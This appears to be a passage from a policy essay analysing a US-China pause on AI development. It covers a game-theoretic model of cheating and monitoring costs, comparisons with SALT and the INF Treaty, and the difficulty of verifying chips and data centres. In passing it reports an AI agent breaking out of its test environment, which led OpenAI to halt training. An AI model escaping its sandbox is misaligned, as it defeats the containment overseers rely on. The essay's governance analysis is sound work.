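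If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but each country keeps installing chips to serve its customers, and in the model its computing power doubles every six months. The later in the pause a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has to cheat with. If it started in month 24, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. If one country cheats and its rival does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both get 1. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about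 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32 per cent:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, which is how much more a pause is worth to it than a race. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain cooperation through month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause is so close to its end that a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart, and Gan's calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach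 an agreement. A leader that needs two months to restart after discovering a breach can support the original agreement only through month 10.9.

Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or other help. Gan suggests that the countries could also commit to equal safety research and verify it, which would make cooperation more valuable and extend the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. A more drastic remedy would be for both countries to stop adding computing power, which in his model would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. SALT I similarly stopped the construction of new silos, but silos, unlike computing power, had no commercial use.

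The dates are only illustrations. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he admits that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a country can restart at once, and that the follower always has 12 months to answer cheating by the leader. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his own scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final stage of AI development first. The basic mechanism needs far fewer assumptions. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, a country that cheats can move faster at the end of it than at the beginning.

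Even when cooperation is "supportable", a race remains possible, because each country will race if it expects the other to. A 32 per cent chance of discovery removes the average gain from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, a risk few defence ministers would accept.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the security risk of transparency. One rough way to include that risk is to raise his price of 27 per unit of monitoring. If exposed secrets added 10 to that price, the shortest tolerable catch-up time would rise from 6.89 to about 9.4 months, and cooperation would end around month 9. This adjustment still understates Coe and Vaynman's point, because information from inspections can also make it more tempting to break the deal.

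Equality between the rivals helped make SALT possible, but in this model it works against a pause. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's original price no agreement can begin. Between two countries with equally capable AI, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, and never starts if it is six. The best Chinese models scored close to the best American ones in 2026, so these cases may be more relevant than the main example. Parity could make both governments more willing to sign but give each less time to react. In 1972 a small Soviet lead would not have mattered much, because American submarines could still have retaliated. It is unclear what would give similar protection to a country that had fallen behind in AI.

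Fear of a race can also weaken an agreement, even though Jervis's ideal partner is one that dreads an agreement's collapse. When Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would then rather stay paused and lose its position than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race is low enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

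### Companies, copies and data centres

Unlike the limits in SALT and the INF Treaty, a cap on AI would fall mainly on private companies. In September, when an AI agent broke out of its test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. According to Constantin, the company said this came at "a real competitive cost". A government that signed a treaty would have to impose such limits on all its companies at once and convince its rival that none of them was cheating. But companies employ thousands of people who change jobs, talk to one another and sign petitions, so a secret programme would be hard to hide, at least in a country where employees can safely report one.

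Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. Once a Soviet crew had destroyed an SS-20 in front of inspectors, that missile was gone, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. A treaty could therefore hardly abolish a class of existing models as the INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles. It could more plausibly limit the training of new models, because training requires chips, which can't be copied the way software can.

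However, the same chips are useful to civilians. The SS-20 had no civilian use, but a data centre that trains models can also answer customers' questions, and its owner will want to keep doing so during a pause. This puts AI among the technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, where Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms control agreements. AI also changes faster than missiles did, and even missiles changed fast enough for MIRVs to undermine SALT I's freeze within its five years. Altman and Brockman's limits are supposed to change as safety improves, which is sensible, but two governments would have to argue about relative gains again at every revision.

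The small number of leading countries makes an agreement easier. A treaty between the United States and China could cover most of the leading AI work, whereas the naval treaty of 1922 needed five powers. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting chips at the factory.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip with its cooling needs 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, and satellite images can show its power lines and cooling equipment. But 5,000 chips need only 7.5 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory might use. The less computation a dangerous model needs for training, the more a secret site can look like an ordinary factory.
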